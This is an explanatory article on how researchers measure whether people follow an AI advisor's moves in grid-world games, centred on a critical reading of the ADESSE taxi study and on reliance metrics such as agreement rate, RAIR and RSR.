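# Measuring whether people follow an AI agent's advice in grid-world games, and how confident they are in their own choices

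## How an advice game works and what researchers try to measure

An advice game is a computer game in which a trained AI agent, here called the advisor, recommends each move and the player decides whether to make it. Choosing a different move counts as an override. Many of these games take place in a grid world, a board of cells on which the player moves step by step. In *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for example, people play a taxi driver who gets a suggestion for the next cell at every step. In the driving simulator of *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the advisor suggests a direction at each intersection, and players are told in the instructions that it will sometimes make mistakes.

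Researchers use such games to study whether people making a series of connected decisions take a machine's advice, whether they trust the machine, and whether they think they know better.

### A board small enough to work out by hand

Take a board of nine cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | | | |
| **Middle** | player | | |
| **Bottom** | | wall | charger |

The player wants to reach the charger and can move up, down, left or right. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a robot in this situation gets +10 points for reaching the charger, −1 for an ordinary step and −5 for hitting a wall. We assume that reaching the charger ends the game, that the edge of the board counts as a wall, and that a player who hits a wall stays put.

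The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. On this board, that is only the player's cell. In a taxi game, it also has to include details such as the time of day and the likely demand for rides, because a street corner that is a good place to wait at six can be a bad one at ten. An action is a move, and the reward function is the rule for awarding points.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. For example, "Go right if the way is clear, otherwise go up" is a policy. It is a bad one because it takes the player past the charger and into the top right corner, where the player bumps into the edge forever, losing five points each time.

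To compare actions properly, one needs a number that looks beyond the next step. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then continuing by a given policy. If play after the first move is perfect, the Q-values in the starting cell are these:

| First move | Points at once | Best total from the next cell | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −1 | 9 | 8 |
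| Up | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Down | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Left | −5 | 8 | 3 |

An advisor that always picks the action with the highest Q-value will mark "right". Its policy is π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), where s is the state and the maximum is taken over the actions a. The taxi advisor of Schleibaum and colleagues follows the same rule. However, the 8 for going right assumes that the player will then go right again and down. Someone who takes the advice once and then wanders off will not get the 8, so how well a Q-value predicts a person's score depends on how closely their later moves match the ones it assumes.

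The table adds up future points at full value. Designers of agents usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 6.2 and going up about 3.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so right, up and down all score −1 and the advisor has no basis for choosing among them.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns these numbers from the rewards that follow its own actions, without anyone labelling the correct move. One standard method starts with a guess, perhaps zero, for every pair of state and action. There are 28 such pairs here (seven cells with four moves each). After each move, the agent shifts its estimate for that move towards the points it received plus its highest current estimate for any move from the next cell. It must also sometimes try moves that look inferior, or it may never discover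 a better route. A table of 28 entries is easy to fill, but a city full of taxis and passengers would need too large a table. There, a neural network approximates the Q-values instead, which is why the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Approximations can be wrong, so the player has to decide whether to follow the agent's advice.

### What linked moves change

According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), most research on AI-assisted decisions studies one-off judgements, in which the AI offers one prediction and the user accepts or overrides it. For example, when someone decides whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, their answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

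A long series of such judgements differs from a game of linked moves, though researchers sometimes call both "sequential". In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users work through a series of separate problems, such as medical diagnoses. For each one, they answer, see the AI's prediction, revise their answer, learn whether they were correct and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. Their trust carries over from one problem to the next, but their answers don't affect the problems that follow.

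In a sequential decision game, each move affects the situation the player faces next. Suppose the player on the small board ignores the advice to go right and goes up. The player loses one point, the same as for the advised move, so they can't tell from the score that they made a mistake. They lose two more points later because the mistake adds two steps.

The player is now in the top left corner, and the advisor must recommend a move there, which it would not have had to do if the player had gone right. "Right" and "down" both have a Q-value of 7 in that corner. Suppose the advisor marks "down" and the player, already on the way around the top, goes right. The player has now overridden the advice twice in two moves. The first override was an error that lost two points, and the second lost no points.

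Two people who start on the same board may soon face different choices, partly because of how they treated earlier advice. Overriding the advice is also not always a mistake, because one move in a grid world can be a little worse than another, much worse, or just as good. In a classification task, the advice is typically either correct or incorrect.

### Why builders of explanations care

Much of this research comes from people who build heatmaps, arrows or short texts to explain why an AI agent recommends a move. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a good explanation teaches people when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions. They object that researchers too often ask only for users' opinions on whether they liked or understood the explanation. A person can be very satisfied with an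 explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. They want researchers to test whether explanations change behaviour and use the ratings as a complement.

Researchers call accepting bad advice over-reliance and rejecting good advice under-reliance, and they aim to reduce both. Simply increasing agreement with the advisor would be the wrong target, because an explanation that makes people accept every recommendation will also make them accept the bad ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. They list explanations by example and by input feature among the methods that had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately, and they note frequent reports that explanations increase over-reliance.

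One response is to stop asking people to make this judgement. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a wildfire game on a grid in which the system removes the moves its agent rates lowest and lets the player choose among the rest. The system rescales the agent's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst 0, adds a small random boost to every score except the best, and keeps the actions that score within a set distance of the best. Without the boost, "right" on the charger board would score 1, "up" and "down" 0.6, and "left" 0. A distance of 0.5 would remove only "left", and a distance of 0.3 would leave only "right".

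Among 1,600 participants, players with this support scored about 30% higher than those playing on their own and over 2% higher than the agent alone. If such systems spread, it may matter less whether people can judge advice. But they suit only cases where a designer is willing to take options away. Researchers also can't tell whether a player would have followed advice to avoid a move that was removed, so to learn how people treat advice, they still need games in which players are free to ignore it.

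### Agreement, reliance, trust and self-confidence

Agreement is the easiest of these to record. Schleibaum and colleagues write a for the advised action and a′ for the action the person takes, and they say that the person follows the advice when a′ = a. But this shows only that the two moves match. A player who had decided to go right before seeing advice to go right agrees with the advisor without relying on it.

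Reliance means acting on advice because the advisor gave it, so whether someone relied on advice depends on what they would have done without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when someone's initial decision already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the final decision. Researchers therefore usually ask for a decision before showing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that people can form their own prediction about each case. If a game marks the advised cell from the start of every turn, it does not record what the player would have chosen before seeing the advice.

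The log can also record an override when a player has arguably used the advice. For example, a player might see "right" marked, take it as a hint that the charger is somewhere to the right, and set off around the top of the board.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The paper describes reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. A player may think the advisor is excellent but override it because they enjoy finding the route themselves, or think it is mediocre but follow it because they are lost and short of time.

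There is evidence that people's trust in an automated aid can differ from their reliance on it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study of radiologists who judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Neither result comes from a game of linked moves, but they are reason enough not to infer trust from behaviour, or behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

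Scharowski and colleagues list self-confidence, along with workload and the risks of the task, among the factors other than trust that influence reliance. Self-confidence isn't the opposite of trust, since a player who knows the board by heart may be confident in both their own route and the advisor's.

In advice games, the more specific quantity is relative confidence, which is how sure players are that their own choice was better than the advisor's. This differs from confidence that the choice was good. The player in the top left corner who goes right against the advice to go down can be certain that the move was good and also be correct that it was no better than the advised one. Overriding advice doesn't imply high relative confidence either, because people sometimes ignore advice just to see what will happen.

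### Rating scales and study designs

A log of moves doesn't record trust or confidence, so researchers ask players about them, mostly with Likert items. A Likert item is a question or statement with a short ordered set of answers, for instance from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The answers are ordered but may not be evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 need not represent the same change in feeling as the step from 4 to 5. Two players who feel the same way may also choose different numbers. To measure an attitude like trust, researchers often add or average several items into one score. Scharowski and colleagues mention a widely known trust scale with 12 items. A single item is quicker to answer, but the result then depends heavily on how players interpret one sentence.

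In a within-subject design, every participant experiences every condition, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. Park and colleagues did this with 121 people, each of whom saw three AI advisors respond to eight everyday moral dilemmas. Participants most often wanted to consult the advisor that reasoned from the values they themselves prioritised but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. They chose it 40% of the time. Because everyone saw all three advisors, this preference cannot be due to one advisor having been shown to a friendlier group.

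The weakness of the design is that people learn as they play. After one round of a grid game, a player knows the rules and perhaps how the advisor behaves, and will probably do better in the second round whatever the researchers change. The standard precaution is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with one condition and half with the other. This spreads the effect of practice over both conditions but doesn't remove it.

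In a between-subject design, each participant experiences only one condition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, sets out to compare people who receive explanations of an agent's behaviour with people who receive none, on trust, satisfaction, mental effort and the ability to identify why the agent failed. Participants can't carry what they learn in one condition into the other. But some people play better or are more trusting to begin with, and it usually takes more participants for those differences to even out between the groups.

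## A controlled experiment: the taxi game with an AI advisor

Schleibaum and colleagues wanted to find out how explanations influence whether people follow an AI agent's advice. They had 28 people drive an imaginary taxi for 24 moves each and logged every move. In a questionnaire, they asked players how much they had followed the advice, how confident they were that they had chosen better, and what their strategy was. The published results cover the players' satisfaction, speed and score, but not how often they followed the advice or how they answered those three questions.

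### The game and its advisor

The city is a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each step represents ten minutes, and the taxi can stay put or move one or two cells horizontally, vertically or diagonally. If moves run in straight lines, a player in the middle of the board has 17 options, compared with four on the charger board. The player earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 point for each step without one. A full shift lasts nine hours, or 54 steps, and starts in a random cell at a random time.

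The advisor consists of two neural networks. One predicts how many people will request a taxi in each cell during the next step. It has 20 inputs, including the cell's position, the requests there now and up to 30 minutes earlier, nearby points of interest, the hour, the weekday and the weather. Schleibaum and colleagues trained and validated it on records of 186 million trips by New York's yellow taxis between January 2015 and June 2016. That is roughly 2,400 trips every ten minutes, or an average of about six per cell across 400 cells, though the trips are not spread evenly. On test data the predictions were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average. The records contain only trips that took place, as the researchers acknowledge, so they leave out people who waited for a taxi but didn't get one.

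The other network turns these predictions into advice by estimating the Q-value of each possible move from the predicted requests and the number of available taxis in each cell. The researchers trained it with dueling double deep Q-learning. "Double" means that one network picks the best next action and a second one estimates its value, which reduces overestimation of Q-values. "Dueling" means that the network separately estimates how good the situation is and how much better or worse each move is within it.

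The discount factor is 0.99, so a fare six steps away counts for 94% of its value, and one at the end of a 54-step shift for 58%. This gives later fares considerable weight in the advisor's choices, but the people in the experiment played only twelve steps at a time. Schleibaum and colleagues describe training for the full shift and mention no adjustment for the shorter game. Advice to give up a point now and head for a busier district may therefore bring a benefit only after the game has ended. A player who knows that two steps remain could be right to override that advice and take the nearest fare.

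### Two ways to explain the same advice

In both versions of the game a blue square marked the advised cell. The versions differed in how they explained the advice.

One version used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method for explaining systems whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to read. LIME makes many small changes to the system's inputs and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to these samples, giving more weight to those closest to the actual situation. The simple model shows which inputs mattered most for this particular output, but it may be wrong about other situations. Schleibaum and colleagues applied LIME to the whole advisor and displayed the results as saliency maps, which colour the grid by influence. A map might show, for example, how much the current requests in each cell contributed to the advice. Players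 got five maps at every step, which the researchers expected them to find overwhelming.

The other version used ADESSE, the researchers' own method, which has three parts.

The first part is a short list of the inputs that contributed most to the predicted demand in a cell. Players could call up this list for the taxi's current cell, the advised cell and the next few cells on the advisor's preferred route. The ranking comes from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when a given input is added. Suppose a network predicts 5 requests when it knows neither the hour nor the weather, 9 when it knows only the hour, 6 when it knows only the weather and 12 when it knows both. The hour adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 5. The weather adds 1 or 3, so its contribution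 is 2. Together they account for the full rise from 5 to 12. For most of the models in the paper, SHAP took more than two minutes when applied to the whole advisor, so the researchers used it only for the demand predictions and chose LIME for the comparison.

The second part is a heatmap of supply and demand. Each cell g gets an index:

φ(g) = 0.75 × ρ(g)/τ(g) + 0.25 × ρ(g)/ρ̄

Here ρ(g) is the number of predicted requests in the cell, τ(g) is the number of available taxis there, and ρ̄ is the average number of predicted requests per cell across the city. A cell with 6 requests and 3 taxis, in a city with an average of 2 requests per cell, scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. With only 1 taxi in the cell, the index rises to 5.25 because there is less competition for the same passengers.

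If that last taxi leaves, though, the index drops to 0, because Schleibaum and colleagues set it to 0 wherever no taxis are available, presumably to avoid dividing by zero. The heatmap marks 0 in the darkest red, so a cell with six waiting passengers and no competitors looks the same as a cell with no passengers. The paper doesn't report how often this happened during play. Where it did, the heatmap could steer a player away from good advice, because the advisor uses the separate counts of requests and taxis, not the index.

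The third part is an arrow in every cell, pointing to where the advisor would send a taxi that was in that cell now. Darker arrows mark cells where the choice of move matters more. To measure this, the researchers use state importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the actions a available in state s. If all moves have the same Q-value, the importance is zero and the choice makes no difference. Schleibaum and colleagues rescale importance at every step so that the most important cell gets 1 and the least important gets 0. A dark arrow therefore marks a cell that matters more than other cells at that moment, but players can't use it to judge whether this step matters more than the last.

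The measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) gave a trained agent a limited number of chances to advise a learner. One of their methods gives advice only in states whose importance exceeds a threshold. They reasoned that at some moments in a game any move will do, while at others a single move can win or lose. In their Pac-Man experiments, importance rose and fell in regular peaks. They took the formula from Clouse, who had earlier applied it to the learner's own Q-values as a rough gauge of the learner's confidence.

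State importance depends on the worst available move, which a sensible player may never consider, so it is a poor guide to how many points a plausible override loses. On the charger board, all seven cells where the player can stand have an importance of 5, because the worst move in each is to bump into a wall, which loses five points and leaves the player in the same place. Yet the second-best move gives up two points in the starting cell and nothing in the top left corner.

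ADESSE's heatmap and arrows also give players a lot of information about the game itself. They show where demand exceeds supply and what the advisor would do from any cell, which players can use to plan their own routes. The LIME maps show which inputs influenced the current advice, and they are much harder to use for planning. So if players score higher with ADESSE, the reason may be that they understand the advisor better or just that they know more about the city.

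### Players, instructions and questions

The 28 participants were 17 men and 11 women, with an average age of 29. Eighteen lived in Germany, six in Israel, three in the United States and one in Finland, and 22 had at least a bachelor's degree. Schleibaum and colleagues say they recruited from the demographic group of drivers for services such as Uber, but don't report whether any participants had driven for a living.

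In a within-subject design, each person played one twelve-step trial with ADESSE and one with LIME. A randomly chosen half started with LIME.

Before playing, participants read that they were a taxi driver who should maximise the reward. The instructions explained the reward function, the possible moves, the colours on the board (yellow for the taxi, blue for the advice and black for the taxi's previous location), the running score and other information fields, the web page's controls, and the type of explanation. Because everyone was told the reward function, the study can't show what happens when players don't know it, though other experiments address this. The researchers don't mention telling participants how good the advisor was or giving a warning, like the one in the driving simulator, that it could make mistakes.

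Four multiple-choice questions then checked whether participants had understood the game:

- Which square marks the taxi, the blue or the yellow one?
- Which of the two marks the advice?
- Away from the city borders, can the taxi move up to two cells or up to four in each direction?
- Is the goal to minimise or to maximise the reward?

None of these tests whether players knew what a drop-off was worth, or that they were free to reject the advice.

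The questions about advice were as follows, in the researchers' wording:

- "How much did you follow the given advices (marked with blue)?" Players answered on a 5-point Likert scale.
- For anyone who "didn't follow the advices all the time", the next question was "How confident are you, that you chose better than the given advices?" This too had a 5-point scale.
- "Please explain your strategy." Players answered in an open text field.

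The second question is about relative confidence, and participants give a single answer for all their overrides in a trial. Someone who overrode the advice three times, twice with certainty and once on a whim, has to give one number for all three.

Players also rated their agreement with seven statements about the explanations, again on a 5-point scale. The statements were that the explanations helped them understand how the agent computed its advice, were satisfying, were sufficiently detailed, were sufficiently complete, helped them know how to make decisions, and let them know how reliable and how trustworthy the agent was.

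The main text and the appendix describe the procedure differently. According to the main text, only a randomly selected set of participants described their strategy and rated their confidence, and the researchers don't give the size of that set. In the appendix, these questions are a regular step after each of the two trials. Players also rated the seven statements about explanations, after each trial according to the main text but in a single step after both trials according to the appendix. The timing could affect the answers, because players who rate the first explanation before seeing the second have nothing to compare it with, and those who rate both at the end may exaggerate the difference.

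### Satisfaction, time and reward

| Average (standard deviation) | ADESSE | LIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, seven items | higher on all seven | lower on all seven | at most 0.01 for each |
| Time to choose a move | 38.78 (15.90) | 52.82 (27.72) | 0.0070 |
| Reward per trial | 98.18 (13.18) | 90.18 (18.13) | 0.0796 |

The standard deviation measures how widely players varied around the average. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. Schleibaum and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.05 in advance.

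The clearest result is for satisfaction. The researchers compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each player's two ratings and so doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. Players preferred ADESSE on every item. But even the two items about reliability and trustworthiness measure whether the explanations let players know how trustworthy the agent is, not whether players trust it. A player who had learned from the explanations that the agent was unreliable could strongly agree with both.

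The difference in time is also significant, although the paper gives no unit for it. The unit is probably seconds, which would make a trial about eight minutes long with ADESSE and ten and a half with LIME. Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that players were faster with ADESSE because they had less to read. They may also have spent less time waiting. In separate computational tests on a board of this size, generating an explanation on a laptop took an average of 1.3 seconds with ADESSE and 10 seconds with LIME. If the game generated explanations live and the recorded time included the wait, waiting would account for almost 9 seconds of the 14-second difference. The researchers don't say whether they prepared the explanations in advance.

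Even a real time saving would be ambiguous. A player may decide quickly because the explanation is clear, or because clicking on the blue square has become a habit. Gyevnar and Towers call time taken a very noisy measure and warn that it need not correlate with effectiveness.

The score is the most direct test of whether explanations improve decisions, and the study does well to include it. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on explainable reinforcement learning published between 2017 and 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether decisions get better. In this study, players scored 8 points more on average with ADESSE. That is less than the value of one extra passenger, since replacing an empty step with a drop-off adds 11 points.

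In the abstract, Schleibaum and colleagues mention the higher reward in the same sentence as "significantly more satisfied", so a reader will easily take "significantly" to cover both. The difference in reward is not statistically significant (p = 0.0796), and the researchers are generous when they write in the results that the data "partially supports" their hypothesis. The reported averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point worse with ADESSE to 17 points better. The results are therefore compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of one and a half passengers in two simulated hours.

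Calculated from the reported figures, the correlation between a player's scores in the two trials is about −0.08, so people who did well in one trial were no more likely than others to do well in the other. The correlation for decision time is about 0.42, so slow players tended to be slow both times. Twelve steps may be too few to separate skill from luck in where passengers appear. Practice between the trials could also have made the scores less consistent.

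Either way, comparing players with themselves did little to make the test of reward more sensitive, because that method removes stable differences between people and there were hardly any here. If the true difference were 8 points and scores varied as much as they did here, researchers would need nearly 70 players for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 28 players, the test could easily miss a real improvement of this size.

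### The missing comparison groups

Everyone in the study received advice, and everyone received explanations. This makes it hard to say what either of them did.

If the 8-point difference is real, ADESSE may have helped players, or it may have had no effect while the five LIME saliency maps at every step confused people. The second possibility is a serious one because the researchers predicted that the LIME maps would overwhelm people. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without explanations in every study, and suggest that in some cases it could contain a plain description of the agent's next action. In the taxi game, showing only a blue square would have worked.

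A group without advice would show how well people drive the taxi by themselves. The wildfire study by Straitouri and colleagues had such a group, but the taxi study didn't. If people who had never seen a blue square also scored around 95, the advice would not have improved scores, however often players followed it.

A group without advice would also help measure reliance, since the taxi log can't show what players would have done without the blue square. Torrey and Taylor faced a similar problem with their artificial learners. A teacher wastes advice on a learner who was about to make the right move anyway, and can avoid this only if the learner announces its intended move first. The taxi players didn't announce their intended moves, but the moves of people who played without advice would at least show which cells players tend to choose unprompted and how often those happen to match the advisor's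 choice.

### How good the advice was

At face value, the players who received advice did better than the advisor. The advisor averaged 6.85 points per step in testing, while the players' scores, divided by twelve steps, were about 8.2 with ADESSE and 7.5 with LIME.

The figures don't show that people beat the advisor, because the comparison isn't fair. The advisor's average comes from test data in which shifts last 54 steps and can begin at any hour, so it may include long stretches of the night with few passengers. The players drove for two simulated hours, possibly in a busy part of town.

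Following the advice was not necessarily correct. An advisor earning 6.85 points per step would collect about 82 points in twelve steps, while players averaged 98 and 90. If the advisor would have scored close to 82 in the games people actually played, some of their overrides must have gained points, and a player who clicked every blue square would have scored below average.

Schleibaum and colleagues tuned the advisor's settings by hand, since they wanted an agent to explain and weren't trying to outperform other taxi systems. They don't present it as the best possible advisor. They assume that it is rational, meaning it seeks the highest expected reward, and that it doesn't deceive the player. An agent can meet both conditions and still give poor advice if its predictions of demand or its Q-values are inaccurate. Letting the advisor play by itself from the players' starting positions would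 largely show how good its advice is, and would require no new participants.

### What the researchers recorded but did not report

Schleibaum and colleagues say they recorded the percentage of steps on which players followed the advice. Of their measures, this is the closest to their stated goal of finding out how explanations influence whether people follow advice. But none of their three hypotheses is about following advice, and the paper doesn't report this percentage for either version of the game, or any results from the questions on following, confidence and strategy.

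This makes the published figures on satisfaction, time and reward harder to interpret, because they fit three different explanations. ADESSE may have led players to follow the advisor more often than LIME did, which would also make decisions faster, since clicking on a marked cell takes little time. It may instead have helped players recognise bad advice, so that they agreed less and perhaps scored higher. Or players may have used the heatmap to drive towards demand and ignored the blue square, agreeing with it only when it happened to lie on their way.

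An agreement rate for each version would narrow down the possible reasons for the improvement, provided that researchers accounted for moves that matched the advice by coincidence. If agreement had risen from, say, 50% with LIME to 80% with ADESSE, players were probably not using the explanations mainly to find fault with the advice. If agreement had fallen while scores rose, the improvement could not be explained simply by players being persuaded to follow the advice more often.

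The questionnaire answers would show how confident players were in their choices, which a log can't record. They could distinguish a player who overrode the advice on half the steps and was very confident of having chosen better from one who overrode it just as often but had no idea whether it helped. Since the log also records rewards, researchers could check whether the confident players earned more. How informative this check would be depends on how many people answered, which is unclear because accounts of the procedure conflict.

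The data needed to compute the agreement rate did exist. In the appendix, Schleibaum and colleagues name two files, game_log.csv, which logs every participant's games, and questionnaire_response.csv, which holds the answers. If all 28 players completed both trials, the log covers 672 moves, 336 with each type of explanation. The paper's entry in the conference proceedings lists neither file, though the paper links to a code repository. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Sören Schleibaum* lists at least seven papers by the first author from 2020 to 2024. ADESSE is the most recent, and the page shows no later analysis. Anyone who has the log could compute the agreement rate in minutes by dividing the number of moves on which the player chose the blue cell by the total number of moves.

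## Action logs: how often players take the advised move

Suppose a player in the taxi game chose the blue cell on 9 of 12 steps, an agreement rate of 75%. Some of those matches may be coincidence. Researchers who study one-off decisions have several measures that allow for this, but nearly all of them require knowing what the player would have done without the advice, which the taxi game didn't record.

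### Measures that need a first choice

Researchers usually measure whether advice changes people's answers by asking them twice, before and after they see it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic problems. Each person answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of every six problems.

Imagine the same procedure in a grid game, with twelve positions that each have one best move. The advisor marks the best move in eight of them and a worse one in four. The player does this:

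| Advice | First choice | Positions | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as the advice | 5 | Keeps it every time |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Switches to the advice twice |
| Wrong | Same as the advice | 1 | Keeps it |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Switches to the advice once |

He and colleagues use four measures that apply directly to this table:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
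| Agreement fraction | final choices that match the advice ÷ all choices | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ cases where the first choice differed from the advice | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches from a wrong first choice to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first choice and right advice | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first choices kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first choice and wrong advice | 2/3 = 0.67 |

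A fifth measure, weight of advice, is for numerical estimates: |final − first| / |advice − first|. Someone who expects 4 passengers, hears the advisor predict 10 and settles on 7 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in the appendix to their review, and their formula for RSR always comes to 1, so it is safer to copy the formulas from elsewhere.)

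Weight of advice makes little sense for moves on a grid, because no move lies partway between "up" and "right". It would suit some games in which players choose numbers. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval battle game in which one AI advisor recommends how many aircraft to send for defence and another recommends how many to send for attack. But players see both recommendations before they enter any numbers, so there is no first estimate to put into the formula.

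Most grid games have the same problem, and of the five measures only the agreement fraction works without a first choice.

This puts them outside current practice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR, nine report RSR, eight report the agreement fraction, eight report the switch fraction, and only one uses weight of advice. The reviewers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because these don't show whether reliance was appropriate. They would therefore have excluded a grid study that reported only an agreement rate. The more recent *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the same pattern. Participants made 50 predictions with AI advice, and the researchers computed RAIR, the agreement fraction, and the share of right final answers among initial disagreements.

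Even when the player's first choice is known, RAIR and RSR don't fully suit grid games, because they cover only disagreements in which either the player or the advisor was right. With 17 possible moves, the two can easily favour different moves, neither of which is the best, and neither measure counts such a step. The measures also leave out positions with two equally good moves, since a player who switches between them has neither corrected nor made a mistake.

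### Three numbers for over-reliance

Researchers compute over-reliance in different ways. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. The player in the example ended up on the advised move in two of the four positions where the advice was wrong, which gives 50%. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right first choices that the player changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements, which gives one in six, or 17%. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives 33%.

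The 50% is high partly because it includes the position where the player had already chosen the advisor's wrong move before seeing the advice. Under-reliance also depends on the denominator. The player ended up rejecting right advice once, which is 12.5% of the right advice, 17% of the initial disagreements, and 33% of the cases where the player was wrong and the advisor right. Two studies that both report "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable, and a study that didn't record players' first choices can report only the version that includes shared mistakes.

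### Subtracting coincidental agreement

The player's first choice matched the advice in six of the twelve positions, and the final move matched it in nine, so the advice accounts for only three of the final matches. A log without first choices would show only the nine matches.

Researchers can still correct the agreement rate if they know from some other source how often the player would have made the advised move anyway. Call that share m. Suppose that on each step the player takes the suggestion with acceptance probability α, and otherwise follows their own policy, which happens to match the advice with probability m. Then

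agreement = α + (1 − α)m, and therefore α = (agreement − m)/(1 − m).

With agreement of 0.75 and m of 0.5, α is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This player accepts advice half the time, not three quarters of the time. The switch fraction in the example is also 0.5, because both numbers measure how often the advice wins when the player would have done something else. (They are equal as long as nobody abandons a first choice that the advice has just confirmed.)

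The correction can be large in real data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply that people's final answers matched the AI's in about 76% of cases, although they accepted only about 29% of the advice that contradicted their first answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people use AI advice too little, although the 76% alone would suggest that they rely on it heavily.

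m should be higher than one divided by the number of moves (about 6% in the taxi game), because a sensible player and a good advisor often want the same cell, where the same passengers are waiting. m rises as both of them play better. The formula also assumes that people are as willing to take advice they were inclined to ignore as advice they half agreed with. A player who deliberately avoids the marked cell can have an agreement rate below m, which makes α negative.

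Chance also makes the estimate of α uncertain. If the 12 steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 9 matches out of 12 would run from about 0.47 to 0.91 (by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples). With m fixed at 0.5, α could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.82, so a single twelve-step game can't distinguish a player who ignores the advisor from one who obeys it most of the time. Longer games help, as does averaging over many players if the question is about people in general. Some researchers instead build a Bayesian model that updates its estimate of α after every move, but no method can estimate α precisely from twelve moves.

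### Why some of the advice has to be bad

If the advisor is always right, a blind follower and an expert who checks every suggestion produce identical logs. For this reason, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made an AI agent sometimes give wrong advice. They also didn't want it to be wrong too often, because earlier research suggested that people may disregard a poor advisor.

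In this study, 286 participants answered 14 questions about short everyday scenarios, and the agent gave wrong advice on five, the same five for everyone. One group got no explanations, and the other seven groups each got one type, such as a decision tree, similar past cases, or a sentence on how the scenario would have to change for the answer to be different. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether right or wrong. People who found the agent easier to understand trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56), but they didn't accept more of its advice.

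With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Silva and colleagues also told participants that a different agent was answering each question, to stop them from adjusting to any one agent's record. This makes the questions easier to compare, but it removes the chance to watch the same advisor succeed and fail throughout, which players have in nearly every grid game.

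Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 121 people who decided whether to lend money to 12 loan applicants. The AI was right about eight applicants and wrong about four. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another saw it with the predicted profit or loss from each option, and a third saw it with the features of the application that mattered most to the AI. Overall, participants followed 81.6% of the right recommendations and 64.9% of the wrong ones. People who saw predicted profits and losses followed 70.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the recommendation, but a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

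Jakubik and colleagues conclude that participants could tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but participants could have produced the observed figures without judging any recommendation. If they had blindly followed the AI on 46.5% of applications and decided the rest by themselves, ignoring the recommendation and getting 65.6% right, they would have matched 81.6% of the right recommendations and 64.9% of the wrong ones, as observed. This calculation assumes that the applications the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the others. Participants didn't make a choice before seeing the recommendation, so the data can't show which explanation is correct. To detect blind following, a study needs to include wrong advice and also measure what people would have done alone.

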